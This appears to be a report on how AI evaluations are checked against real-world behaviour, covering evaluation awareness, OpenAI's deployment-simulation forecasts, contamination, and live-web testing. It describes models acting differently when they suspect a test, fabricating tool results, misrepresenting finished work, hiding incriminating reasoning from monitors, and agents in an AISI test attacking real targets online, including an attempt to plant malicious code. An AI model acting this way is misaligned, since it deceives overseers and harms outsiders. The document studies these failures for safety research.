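Some of the best evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested comes from experiments that change this awareness and observe the effect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes tests by Schoen and colleagues in which reasoning about being evaluated made models take fewer covert actions. The survey also cites Aranguri and Bloom, who found that stated awareness of being tested raised the refusal rate of Kimi K2.5, an openly available model, on FORTRESS, a set of risky requests.

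Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress features associated with fake or suspicious content. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the model's stated awareness of being tested fell a lot and misaligned behaviour rose. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that this happened only in some cases. The result is consistent with Sonnet 4.5 behaving better when it recognises a test, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect, because a model that is less alert to suspicious content may also go along with a shady request it no longer sees as shady.

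Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, however, found that statements of awareness had limited influence on what openly available models did, according to the survey *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They inserted such statements into the models' reasoning and also compared runs with and without them. But a model can remain aware of a test when such statements are removed. The survey also cites a study in which training on documents about how evaluations work made models score as safer without any stated awareness.

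Nayan and colleagues told 35 models either that a harmful request came from a real situation or that a grader would assess the answer. Both messages lowered the rate of compliance, by 5.8 and 4.8 points on average, so some models respond to how a request is framed. But this isn't evidence that models behave well only when they think they are being tested, because the two messages should then have had opposite effects.

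The team also compared six measures of awareness across their models and found that only one of the 15 correlations was significant. They conclude that detecting a test, changing behaviour and being open to manipulation are separate abilities. The lack of significant correlations is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because with about 35 models, a correlation weaker than roughly 0.33 would not count as significant. The one significant correlation was also strong, at −0.79. Models that were better at detecting tests were less influenced by the framing of harmful requests. None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, so the largest current models may behave differently.

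Part of the disagreement may come from treating all test recognition as the same. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates reasoning such as "the user is testing my ability to follow instructions" from "the user is testing my boundaries". Qwen3-32B complied with risky requests 24 to 46 points more often when it thought it was taking the first kind of test. Averaging over both kinds could hide large effects in opposite directions. Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is, if the model carries out a harmful request because it thinks it is being tested on obedience.

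How much recognition matters therefore depends on the claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that a test in which a model sabotages research shows that it can do so under those conditions, whether or not it recognised the test. Recognition weakens claims about how often the model would do so in actual use, especially a claim that it would rarely do so. Testers can check for obvious distortion by removing the transcripts in which the model mentions a test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) did this for a comparison of how openly models admit to following a hint, and the result barely changed. This check can't remove the effect of awareness that the model doesn't mention.

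### When the opportunity itself is the clue

Better simulations may never solve the problem completely, because testers have to prevent a model from doing serious harm during a test, while a deployed model may have real access to a company's servers or money. A sufficiently capable model could look for evidence that its actions have real effects and misbehave only when it found some. It wouldn't need to classify every situation correctly, because it could behave well whenever it was unsure and wait for one case that no safe test could have produced.

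Measures of awareness are also limited by the real transcripts available for comparison. Kissane and colleagues compared their tests with coding sessions and ordinary chats, none of which gave a model a real chance to cause a disaster. Testers could stage a fake deployment that seemed to offer one, but it would also have to be safe, so a capable model could recognise it as a test. Even a win rate of 50% would show only that the judge couldn't tell the tests from the real transcripts the testers had.

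The argument assumes a model that is inclined to misbehave, hides this and can judge when it is safe to do so. None of the experiments above shows such a model. Current models also sometimes mistake real harmful requests for tests, so a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would also behave well in many dangerous real situations. This is some reassurance for now, but it depends on models continuing to make those mistakes.

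Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it. People reviewed a sample of the runs that a judge model had flagged and confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models. But when asked, the Claude models could usually tell the test scenarios apart from ordinary work.

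## Checking evaluation results against what happens after release

The most direct way to test an evaluation's realism is to use it to predict how often a model will misbehave in actual use. Testers record the predicted rate before release, then apply the same grader to a sample of real conversations and compare the two rates. If the test's tasks, its environment or cues that the model was being tested distorted its behaviour, the rates should differ. A match on one behaviour is weak evidence because errors can cancel out, but matches across many behaviours would be unlikely to occur by chance.

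Most of the evidence on how tests compare with actual use is less precise than this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, describes an "evaluation gap" between results before release and behaviour in the real world. It cites two studies:

- Researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10–30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models.
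- In a medical setting with more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark scores still gave some answers that were clinically unsafe or ambiguous.

Both studies show that a model can score well and still fail, but neither tests a forecast. The researchers made the warm models themselves and found the errors by testing those models, so the study compares a poor test with a better one. The medical study observed real use, but the survey gives no rate of unsafe answers. An accurate benchmark score of 90% would still be compatible with some unsafe answers, so without that rate a reader can't tell how misleading the scores were.

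OpenAI's deployment simulation, which replays real conversations with an unreleased model, produces an expected rate that testers can later compare with the real one.

### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
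2. The new model writes the next reply, in a set-up that imitates the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. They add any new kinds to their list, freeze a grader prompt for each kind and count the cases. The share of replies with each misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

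In the main study, the team forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine involved conduct such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies. The team based the forecasts on conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.2, and checked them against about 700,000 conversations from two weeks in March 2026. They also applied the method retrospectively to earlier models.

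The conversations all came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study left out business accounts, programs that call the model directly, and conversations with attached files, so its rates don't cover those uses.

### A forecast that was wrong by a factor of 21

Williams and colleagues measure the difference between a predicted rate *r*₁ and an observed rate *r*₂ with the symmetric multiplicative error:

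error = max(*r*₁/*r*₂, *r*₂/*r*₁)

A perfect forecast has an error of 1. Predicting 10 cases and observing 20 gives an error of 2, and so does predicting 20 and observing 10. To avoid dividing by zero when a sample contains no cases, the team adds half a case to each count and one to the sample size.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. In a sample of 700,000 replies, these rates correspond to about 12 and 250 cases, a difference far too large to be chance.

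GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so assuming no change would have given an error of 3.2. The forecast implied a fall of about 85% from that earlier rate, but the behaviour tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

Most errors were much smaller. OpenAI reports a median of 1.5 across its predictions, although the worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

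### Compared with simpler forecasts

A forecasting method is useful only if it beats easier alternatives. The study compared the simulation with two such baselines. The challenging-prompts baseline uses difficult conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, and OpenAI already reports results on these. The previous-rate baseline assumes the new model will misbehave as often as the last one did.

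For disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the baseline of challenging prompts did so in seven of 13 (54%). Three of the baseline's six misses were ties on extremism, where its score was zero for both models, so it predicted no change. These ties are a weakness, because a test on which every model gets a perfect score can't warn of an increase. But the simulation's lead was small in the ten cases where both methods predicted a direction: it was right in nine and the baseline in seven. If smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 17 of 24 such cases and the baseline in 16.

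The predicted rates also correlated strongly with the observed ones, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of model and misbehaviour. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because some misbehaviours are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4 presented invented facts as true about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, and any forecast that gets such differences roughly right will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates, with a median error of about 1.5 for both.

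The formal test of whether the simulation beat the previous rate used a measure of how surprising the observed count is under each forecast. For a predicted rate *p* and *K* cases in *N* replies, it is

−(*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*))

Lower values are better. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 misbehaviours but slightly worse on average, so the study found no support for the hypothesis that it predicts better than the previous rate (p = 0.66). A few misbehaviours decided this result. The simulation did very well on lying about tools, where the real rate rose from 65 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 207 and it predicted 198. Its poor prediction for fabricated facts, 127 against a real rate of 322, nearly cancelled out that advantage. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. Because the average depends on so few large errors, the test doesn't show that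 the two methods are equally good either.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had a smaller error than the previous-rate baseline on eight of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These are the changes a developer most needs to know about. However, the baseline's error is exactly the size of the change, so it can't be below 1.5 in this group. Nobody knows before release which rates will change. On the nine more stable misbehaviours, the simulation had the smaller error on only three.

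### When the forecasts were made

The team preregistered the study, meaning they recorded their predictions and statistical tests before seeing the results. They then revised the predictions once and later corrected the analysis.

| Version | Timing | Test against previous rate | Test against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecasts | 6 March, before GPT-5.4's release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
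| Revised forecasts | 20 April, after release but before the team saw the outcomes | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Corrected analysis | After the team saw the outcomes | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The revision made the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team had seen the real rates, so they couldn't have adjusted the forecasts to match. But only the first version was a forecast in the ordinary sense, and it didn't significantly beat either baseline.

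Both corrections made the method look worse. One fixed a programming error that had weakened the challenging-prompts baseline. The other fixed GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, which the team had recorded as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Williams and colleagues say that the final result against challenging prompts shouldn't count as confirmatory, even though its p-value is below 0.05. They deserve credit for publishing all three versions, which lets readers see how much the conclusion changed. OpenAI's staff did all of this work, and outsiders can check the arithmetic but not the underlying counts.

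### The set-up or the conversations?

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people's conversations with the new model differ from the old ones. To separate the two causes, the team ran another simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to openings from its own real conversations. Any difference between that simulation and GPT-5.4's real rate must come from the set-up, apart from chance. The remaining error comes from the change in conversations:

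forecast / real rate = (forecast / rate with GPT-5.4's own conversations) × (rate with GPT-5.4's own conversations / real rate)

If the evaluation set-up halves the apparent rate of a misbehaviour and the use of old conversations doubles it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is right by accident.

The set-up caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect set-up, the worst error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21, so the set-up must account for a factor of at least 8 in the error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was generating replies with different software from the real product's, and say they have since fixed this. That is encouraging because developers have more control over their own software than over what people will ask.

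Using more recent conversations may also help, because misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. This evidence is tentative, since changes to the product's instructions during those weeks may explain some of the variation.

### Whether replayed conversations look like tests

Replay avoids most of the clues in an artificial test because the user's messages are real. In one check, GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts and classified each as a test or real use. In every group of standard tests, it labelled 98.9–100% of transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of replayed ones. The standard tests included SWE-bench and a mathematics competition, and the model often recognised them from exam-style questions or requests for a file called `solution.py`. The real conversations it mistook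 for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The team also counted how often the model reasoned about how someone might be grading or overseeing it. The model did this in 0.12% of real conversations and 62–76% of alignment tests. On every measure of recognition in the study, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

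In this check, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. In an actual forecast, a new model continues text that its predecessor wrote, and might notice that the text isn't its own. Also, only the last reply in a replayed transcript is new, so a reader has little new text to judge. The result is strong evidence that replay removes the obvious signs of a test, but weaker evidence that a more capable successor would find no signs at all.

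### Simulating an agent's tools

Replay is harder when the model works as an agent, because its next step may depend on files, websites or services that have changed since the original conversation. An unreleased model connected to the live versions could delete data or leak secrets. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 imitate the tools while GPT-5.5 did the work. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent.

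The imitating model had four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that a repeated command could get the same result, including any failure
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in an isolated container where it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

Each of the four kinds of help improved realism on its own, and together they raised the realism win rate from 11.6% to 49.5%. The original session becomes less useful if the new model takes a very different route, which is also when a forecast would matter most. The team developed the simulator and the judge's instructions together over eight rounds, so another judge might do better. The team used only sessions for which it had the full state of the code, and simulating a customer's private systems would be harder.

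### The forecasts for later models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that release, uses the method to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5. It predicts that disallowed sexual content will rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that Sol will misrepresent whether it has completed its work about 30% less often. The rates for both models come from simulation, so if the set-up makes a behaviour look half as common in each, the predicted relative change will still be right. OpenAI called a change significant if p was below 0.1 and didn't correct for testing many behaviours. If it tested 20 behaviours and none had changed, about two would be expected to count as significant.

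The card also reports a check of how closely the simulation matches the real product. When GPT-5.5 replied to its own past conversations, the median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be explained by chance. This check covers only the set-up and does not account for changes in what people ask.

The card does not report how the forecasts for GPT-5.5 turned out, because OpenAI had changed its methods so much that it considered a fair comparison infeasible. OpenAI promises to make such comparisons a priority in future. The card's forecast for harassment is 8.6 per 100,000 replies, while the earlier study measured 63.4 for GPT-5.4, and a reader can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models rather than the changed methods. Developers could avoid this problem by keeping the old graders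 and sampling rules usable until they have checked the forecast.

OpenAI reports a comparison with real use for coding agents inside the company. The simulation predicted that Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Monitoring of staff use later showed an increase of similar size. This is a useful success, but some of the replayed sessions came from a near-final version of Sol, which gave the simulation an advantage over a forecast based only on the old model. A new judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook the simulated session for the real one in 42% of comparisons, still fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing.

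### What replay cannot forecast

The clearest gap is in detecting rare events. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing a single case. Even at OpenAI's stated floor of one in 200,000 messages, a sample of 200,000 has more than a one-in-three chance of containing no cases. Testers could replay more of the risky conversations and adjust the result for their true frequency, but they would have to know which conversations were risky. OpenAI therefore presents the method as an addition to red-teaming and other targeted tests.

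The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. The audit of real conversations after GPT-5.4's release found no new kind, and the team concluded that none occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, or about 20 cases in a sample of 700,000. This conclusion assumes that the audit finds every kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times. The main evidence is that the audit, applied retrospectively, would have found calculator hacking before it reached users in GPT-5.1. This is thin support for assuming perfect detection, because calculator hacking is only one behaviour and a fairly common one.

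Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that the old model lacked. For example, if only the new model can manage someone's email for a week, users won't have asked the old one to do it. The study covered only releases from the GPT-5 series, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work if models' abilities changed suddenly.

The chat simulation also covers only one reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates, which is some reassurance for the behaviours in the study. But a single simulated reply can't show how a user reacts to the new model's advice, or a problem that builds up over a long exchange. Encouraging emotional dependence may be such a problem. Its forecast rate was 10.6 per 100,000 and its real rate was 32.1, although the published figures don't identify the cause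 of the difference.

Comparing a forecast with the rate measured after release can't reveal errors that the grader makes both times. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader misses half of those cases both before and after release. The forecast and the measured rate will both be 10 per 100,000, so the ratio between them will be 1 and the forecast will look perfect.

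Monitors that read a model's reasoning could miss more misbehaviour as models change. Several of OpenAI's graders read the reasoning to find out, for example, whether the model knew that a claim was false. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra also did better in other alignment tests, so at least part of the drop is probably real. But if the monitor relies on Astra's reasoning as it did on Sol's, part of the drop could come from misbehaviour that it no longer detects, and monitoring after release would miss the same cases. To estimate how many, people would need to examine the actions and their results, as well as the reasoning, in a random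 sample of unflagged sessions.

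## Where openness, repeatability and realism conflict

OpenAI's forecasts are realistic because they start from real conversations, but those conversations are private, so outsiders can't repeat the forecasts. Other testers face similar trade-offs when they decide which tasks to publish, whether to let agents use live websites, and how much to reveal about tests on dangerous subjects. They can usually reduce these trade-offs but not eliminate them.

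### Public tasks and held-out tasks

When testers publish a task, its answer can end up in a model's training data. A developer may train on it deliberately or collect a web page that discusses it. The model can then repeat the answer without being able to solve similar problems. A model can also find published answers during the test, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with the answer key to BrowseComp.

A held-out test set avoids much of this, but outsiders can't check its tasks. That is why they had little chance of finding the errors in FrontierMath.

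It is hard to tell how much contamination raises scores. The time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell sharply when METR left out its public tasks, but those tasks also differ from the private ones in other ways, so the drop doesn't show how much contamination raised the score.

Testers can get clearer evidence of contamination if they divide their tasks at random and publish only one half. Suppose each half has 250 tasks, and a model solves 80% of the public ones and 70% of the private ones. The standard error of that gap is about 3.8 points, so a gap of at least 10 points would arise by chance about once in 100 tests. Contamination is then the most likely explanation. Readers can inspect the public half to see what the tasks involve, and rely on the private half for the score.

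Comparing scores on the public and held-out halves of a benchmark misses contamination that raises both scores equally. The text-only model in *MIRAGE* did well on held-out X-ray questions it can't have memorised, so it must have learned patterns they share with the public ones. A random split would show no gap in such a case, because both scores would be too high.

Held-out questions are also only partly secret when testers reach a model through its developer's interface, because the developer receives them, as with ARC Prize's Semi-Private set. Each round of testing exposes the questions again, so the set gradually loses its protection.

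Delayed publication lets outsiders check the tasks later. When testers report a score, they can publish a cryptographic hash of the private task file without revealing its contents. They release the file when they retire the set. Readers can then use the hash to confirm that the released tasks are the ones used for the score, look for broken tasks and re-grade any saved answers. The testers need a steady supply of new tasks and must run some models on both the old and new sets to relate the scores.

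The main drawback of keeping a test set private before releasing it is that any errors are found late. If the set stays private for a year, newer models will have replaced the ones tested by the time outsiders can check the scores. Anyone who has to act on a score sooner needs an independent inspector who can see the private tasks while they are still in use.

Testers can publish one example question immediately. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that this carries a much lower risk of contamination than publishing a whole benchmark. They cite a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Without an example, readers can't tell whether the questions require factual knowledge or reasoning and planning, so they can't tell what a high score means.

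### What public conversations can replace

For the study of deployment simulation, OpenAI published only aggregate rates from its users' conversations, so outsiders who want to use the same method need other conversations. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the users agreed to have their chats released.

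The team took 100,000 WildChat conversations, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply, and compared the rate of each misbehaviour with its rate in actual use. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when the team started from recent private conversations. If the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000 replies, an average error would put the real rate at about 4 or 24 with WildChat, and about 6 or 18 with private conversations.

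WildChat was less useful for comparing models. It correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right half the time. An outsider could use it to estimate how common a fault is, but it isn't reliable enough for choosing between two similar models.

Sheahan and Carroll's (2026) post on OpenAI's alignment blog, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extends the analysis to o3 and GPT-5, so its figures differ from those in the paper. Across the five models, 95% of the forecasts from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Testing with WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although the conversations are older than the behaviour. This is encouraging because outsiders would want to find new faults as well as measure known ones.

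The forecasts were worse for six kinds of misbehaviour that depend on tools or longer tasks, such as misrepresenting whether work is complete. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the rest. An error can't be smaller than 1, so the average for the six should be at least 37. But the post also gives an average error of 3.6 for all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, including these six, so the two figures must come from different calculations. Since nearly all the forecasts were within a factor of 11, a few very large errors probably account for most of the 37.

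The weakness is probably real, because forecasts for the six were also significantly worse on a separate statistical measure. WildChat conversations are mostly short, and about two-thirds of the sample had at most two user messages. The real rates also came from ChatGPT, where people use agents much less than in a coding product such as Codex. The study therefore can't show how well public chats would predict a coding agent's behaviour, and they may predict it less well.

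Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because they usually can't read a model's raw reasoning. For misaligned behaviour, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error from 2.5 to 3.1 in the paper and from 3.6 to 4.0 in the blog post. The paper found no statistically significant difference in the average, but the error for one behaviour, concealed uncertainty, roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer doesn't show the model's uncertainty.

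OpenAI's staff generated the WildChat replies with the same safety systems as the real product and used the company's own graders, neither of which an outsider would have. Someone with only API access would test a slightly different system and have no real rates to check the results against. The error in an outside audit would therefore probably be larger than 2.44.

Public conversations allow comparisons between companies, which can't share private ones with each other. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to look for misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. This may be because both methods mainly detect common faults, such as invented facts, rather than the rare and serious ones that Petri's scenarios target. GPT-5.4 may also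 have been biased towards OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share that bias.

Sheahan and Carroll want developers to compare public collections of conversations with their private data and to support newer collections that include long sessions with tools. Outsiders would learn from each comparison how large an error to expect when they use the public data. But a popular collection could become contaminated, because developers would have a reason to train on it once customers or regulators used it to rank models.

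### Frozen copies, replay and live runs

A test on live websites is realistic, but nobody can repeat it exactly. Zhu and colleagues argue that the right environment depends on the claim being tested. A comparison of two models needs matched conditions, while an evaluation of complete products can use live conditions if the testers limit their conclusion to the conditions they tested.

| Environment | What it is good for | Main weakness |
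|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy of files and web pages | Comparing models, and rerunning the test later | It goes out of date and lacks whatever the testers didn't save |
| Replay of recorded responses | Testing a new model on work that an older one did | It has no response to a request that the older model never made |
| Paired live runs | Comparing two systems as they perform today | The conditions can't be repeated, and the agents may do harm |

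A frozen copy can be unrealistic because it may leave out the timeouts and errors that real services produce. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. A recording keeps those failures, but it has no response to return when the new model does something that wasn't recorded. Their tool simulator uses a language model to generate the missing responses, which makes the test less repeatable because the responses may differ the next time. Testers who use this method should save the generated responses and report what share of all responses were generated.

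In a paired live run, two systems attempt the same tasks at about the same time, so changes to the web affect both. Suppose an older model scored 60% in March. In June the testers run it again beside a new model, and the older one scores 54% while the new one scores 62%. Compared with the March score, the new model seems to lead by 2 points, but under the same conditions it leads by 8. The testers need continued access to the older model and separate accounts for each system. Otherwise, one agent might book the last seat on a flight before the other can.

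Results from a frozen copy may not hold on the live web. Testers can check by running the same system on copies from several dates, or on one copy and the live web, which Zhu and colleagues treat as a test of robustness. If a model scores 70% on copies from January, April and July, a reader has some reason to expect a similar score in October. If it scores 70%, 62% and 55%, the January score applies mostly to the January copy.

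### Agents that act on real targets

Live tests can also harm people who never agreed to take part. On 28 July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a test of hacking ability. AISI investigated and found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs.

Shivam reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that the agents had internet access so they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human reviewer rejected it. AISI wrote in its technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), that the attempts had failed and that it knew of no real-world harm.

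These runs don't give a general rate for AI agents. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, while the other five models took none. AISI had also switched off the safeguards meant to block such misuse, so the results are weak evidence of how often the public versions would do this.

Safety and repeatability conflict in live tests. Testers repeat runs to get a steadier score, but every live run gives the agent another chance to do damage. If each run has an 8% chance of an unsanctioned action, a test with 20 independent runs has about an 81% chance of at least one.

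AISI ran the agents in virtual machines to isolate them from its other systems, but the open internet connection left everyone outside the institute exposed. AISI discovered the problem three days after the tests began on 25 July, though containing it then took only about an hour. Staff could stop an agent sooner by watching the traffic during a test than by investigating an alert.

Agents could have searched for tools on copies of common software sites that allowed downloads but not uploads, posts or messages. A page request can also carry data out, so the testers would have to restrict which addresses an agent could contact. Real attackers deceive strangers, which an agent in this set-up couldn't do. Testers could use volunteers or simulated people to test deception, but that would be somewhat less realistic.

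### Redacting dangerous material

Some test questions would help people make weapons, so publishing them could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks that takes this risk into account. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat behind the test, its construction and grading, the methods for drawing out the model's abilities, the results, a comparison with people or another baseline, and the interpretation. A report gets one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. Only information in the report itself counts, so a link to another paper is not enough.

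STREAM asks for at least one example question and answer from each test. The developer can redact the dangerous parts if readers can still see how complex the task is. One of the standard's invented examples hides the name of the pathogen and the laboratory steps but shows what kinds of information the answer must contain and roughly how long the hidden passages are. It also gives the question's difficulty, which is in the 54th percentile. Without that figure, a developer could make a test look harder or easier by picking an unusual question.

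Some details, such as ways around a model's safeguards, are too sensitive to publish even in this form. The developer can instead give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and confirm in the report that it has done so. If the body also provides a statement about them, STREAM deducts nothing for the omission.

Many of the criteria cover details that rarely need redaction, such as the number of questions, the answer format, the graders' qualifications and the number of runs. These details can change what a result seems to mean. Reed and colleagues describe a virology skills test on which OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59%, which suggests that o3 was no better. OpenAI had asked the models to pick a single correct answer. When the test's developer, SecureBio, used its harder format, which requires finding all the correct answers, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

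Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against the 23 criteria in STREAM. Each of 16 criteria was met, in full or in part, by at least one report, but no report met the other seven. None included an example question or a full account of how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities. Google's report also left out the scores of human experts. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests.

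The three reports came out before STREAM did, so the developers weren't trying to meet it. Reed and colleagues chose them because they were unusually detailed for the time, and they think reporting has generally improved. Their results are evidence about what developers used to leave out, and newer reports may do better. STREAM also covers only the reporting, so a thorough account of a badly flawed test could get a perfect score.

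*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, sets out what testers should publish, what they should share with trusted experts and what they should keep private. Like STREAM, it recommends publishing a redacted example question. But it recommends that testers share most details of how they strengthened a model only with trusted experts, while STREAM calls for a public list of methods and requires a detailed description for full marks. The Forum acknowledges that many experts would prefer to publish these details.

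Under the Frontier Model Forum's scheme, the right level of disclosure can also depend on the result. If a test reveals a weakness that people could exploit, the testers may withhold the findings until someone fixes it, or share them more widely after a set period such as 12 months. This is sensible for safety, but it could bias the public record towards reassuring results, because alarming ones would appear with few details or none. Testers could reduce the bias by publishing a list of planned tests and later stating which results they had withheld.

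Some of the experts the Forum consulted want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Their argument is persuasive because the details of a test the model failed are less likely to help an attacker, and the public needs those details to judge whether the testers tried hard enough to find the ability.

### What an independent inspector can check

A statement from an independent body may mean that it received the missing information, checked it or repeated the test. Readers can rely on the statement only for what the body did. For example, Reed and colleagues suggest that an outside party could confirm that testers followed best practice in drawing out a model's abilities. That would make a low score on a dangerous task more credible, but it wouldn't show that the questions were sound.

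An inspector can check a held-out test set by solving a random sample of its tasks without seeing the reference answers, then comparing the two sets of answers. If the inspector examines 50 of 500 tasks and finds eight broken, the estimated share of broken tasks is 16%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 29%. This is precise enough to warn readers that the test has a problem, and the inspector can publish the figure without revealing any tasks. The sample has to be random, unlike the one in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified.

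When conversations are private, the inspector could write the grader's instructions and choose the sampling rule, while the developer runs the grader on its own systems and releases only the counts. Someone outside OpenAI could then check the average error of 1.75 without taking copies of the conversations. The inspector would still need to read a small sample to find out how often the grader is wrong, so users would have to be told that an inspector might read their conversations.

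The inspector should also be free to publish its own account. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that assesses models, publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It also publishes corrections if it finds errors or changes its mind.

An inspector who is independent of the developer may still have ties to the test. SecureBio created the virology test and two of its staff helped to write STREAM, so it would be a poor choice to check either. McCaslin and colleagues describe testers and reviewers working under intense time pressure before a release, and an inspector can't do as much in two days as in two months. The statement should therefore include how long the inspection took and what the inspector asked for but didn't get.

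### Which conflicts more money could solve

A tester with unlimited money could write new tasks for every round and publish the old ones. Openness would then conflict with preventing contamination only while each set was in use. During that time the conflict is unavoidable, because anyone can train a model on a public task.

More money would also improve public conversation data. WildChat is old and has few long conversations, but a developer or government could pay for a newer collection that includes work with agents. The new data would still differ somewhat from ordinary use, since people who agree to share their chats may avoid embarrassing or confidential subjects.

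Testers can't rerun an agent on the live web as it was last year, whatever their budget. But a single run rarely has to be both live and repeatable. Testers can run the agent once on a frozen copy and once on the live web, and report both results, much as ARC Prize reported GPT-6 Astra's scores in two harnesses. The main obstacle is the cost of the second run.

Realism and safety inevitably conflict in a test of whether a model would cause serious damage if it had a real chance. AISI's test, however, was meant to measure hacking skill. AISI could probably have measured most of that skill with a more restricted internet connection, so the test did not have to put strangers at risk.

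Dangerous instructions must stay secret no matter how much a developer spends. When a report leaves out the number of runs or the published scores of human experts, the omission looks more like habit, because secrecy can't explain it and developers have often disclosed what a rival left out. If a developer withholds something because it is dangerous or commercially valuable, the report should name the missing item and say who has seen it, so that readers can tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

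## Assessing one release step by step

TensorBench, released in June 2026, tests whether coding agents can add features to Scorch. Scorch extends the machine-learning library PyTorch with support for sparse tensors (arrays of numbers that are mostly zeros). The developers ran seven agents once on each of 199 tasks. The strongest, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, passed 64.8%, and the weakest, Qwen3-Coder in the OpenHands harness, passed 22.1%.

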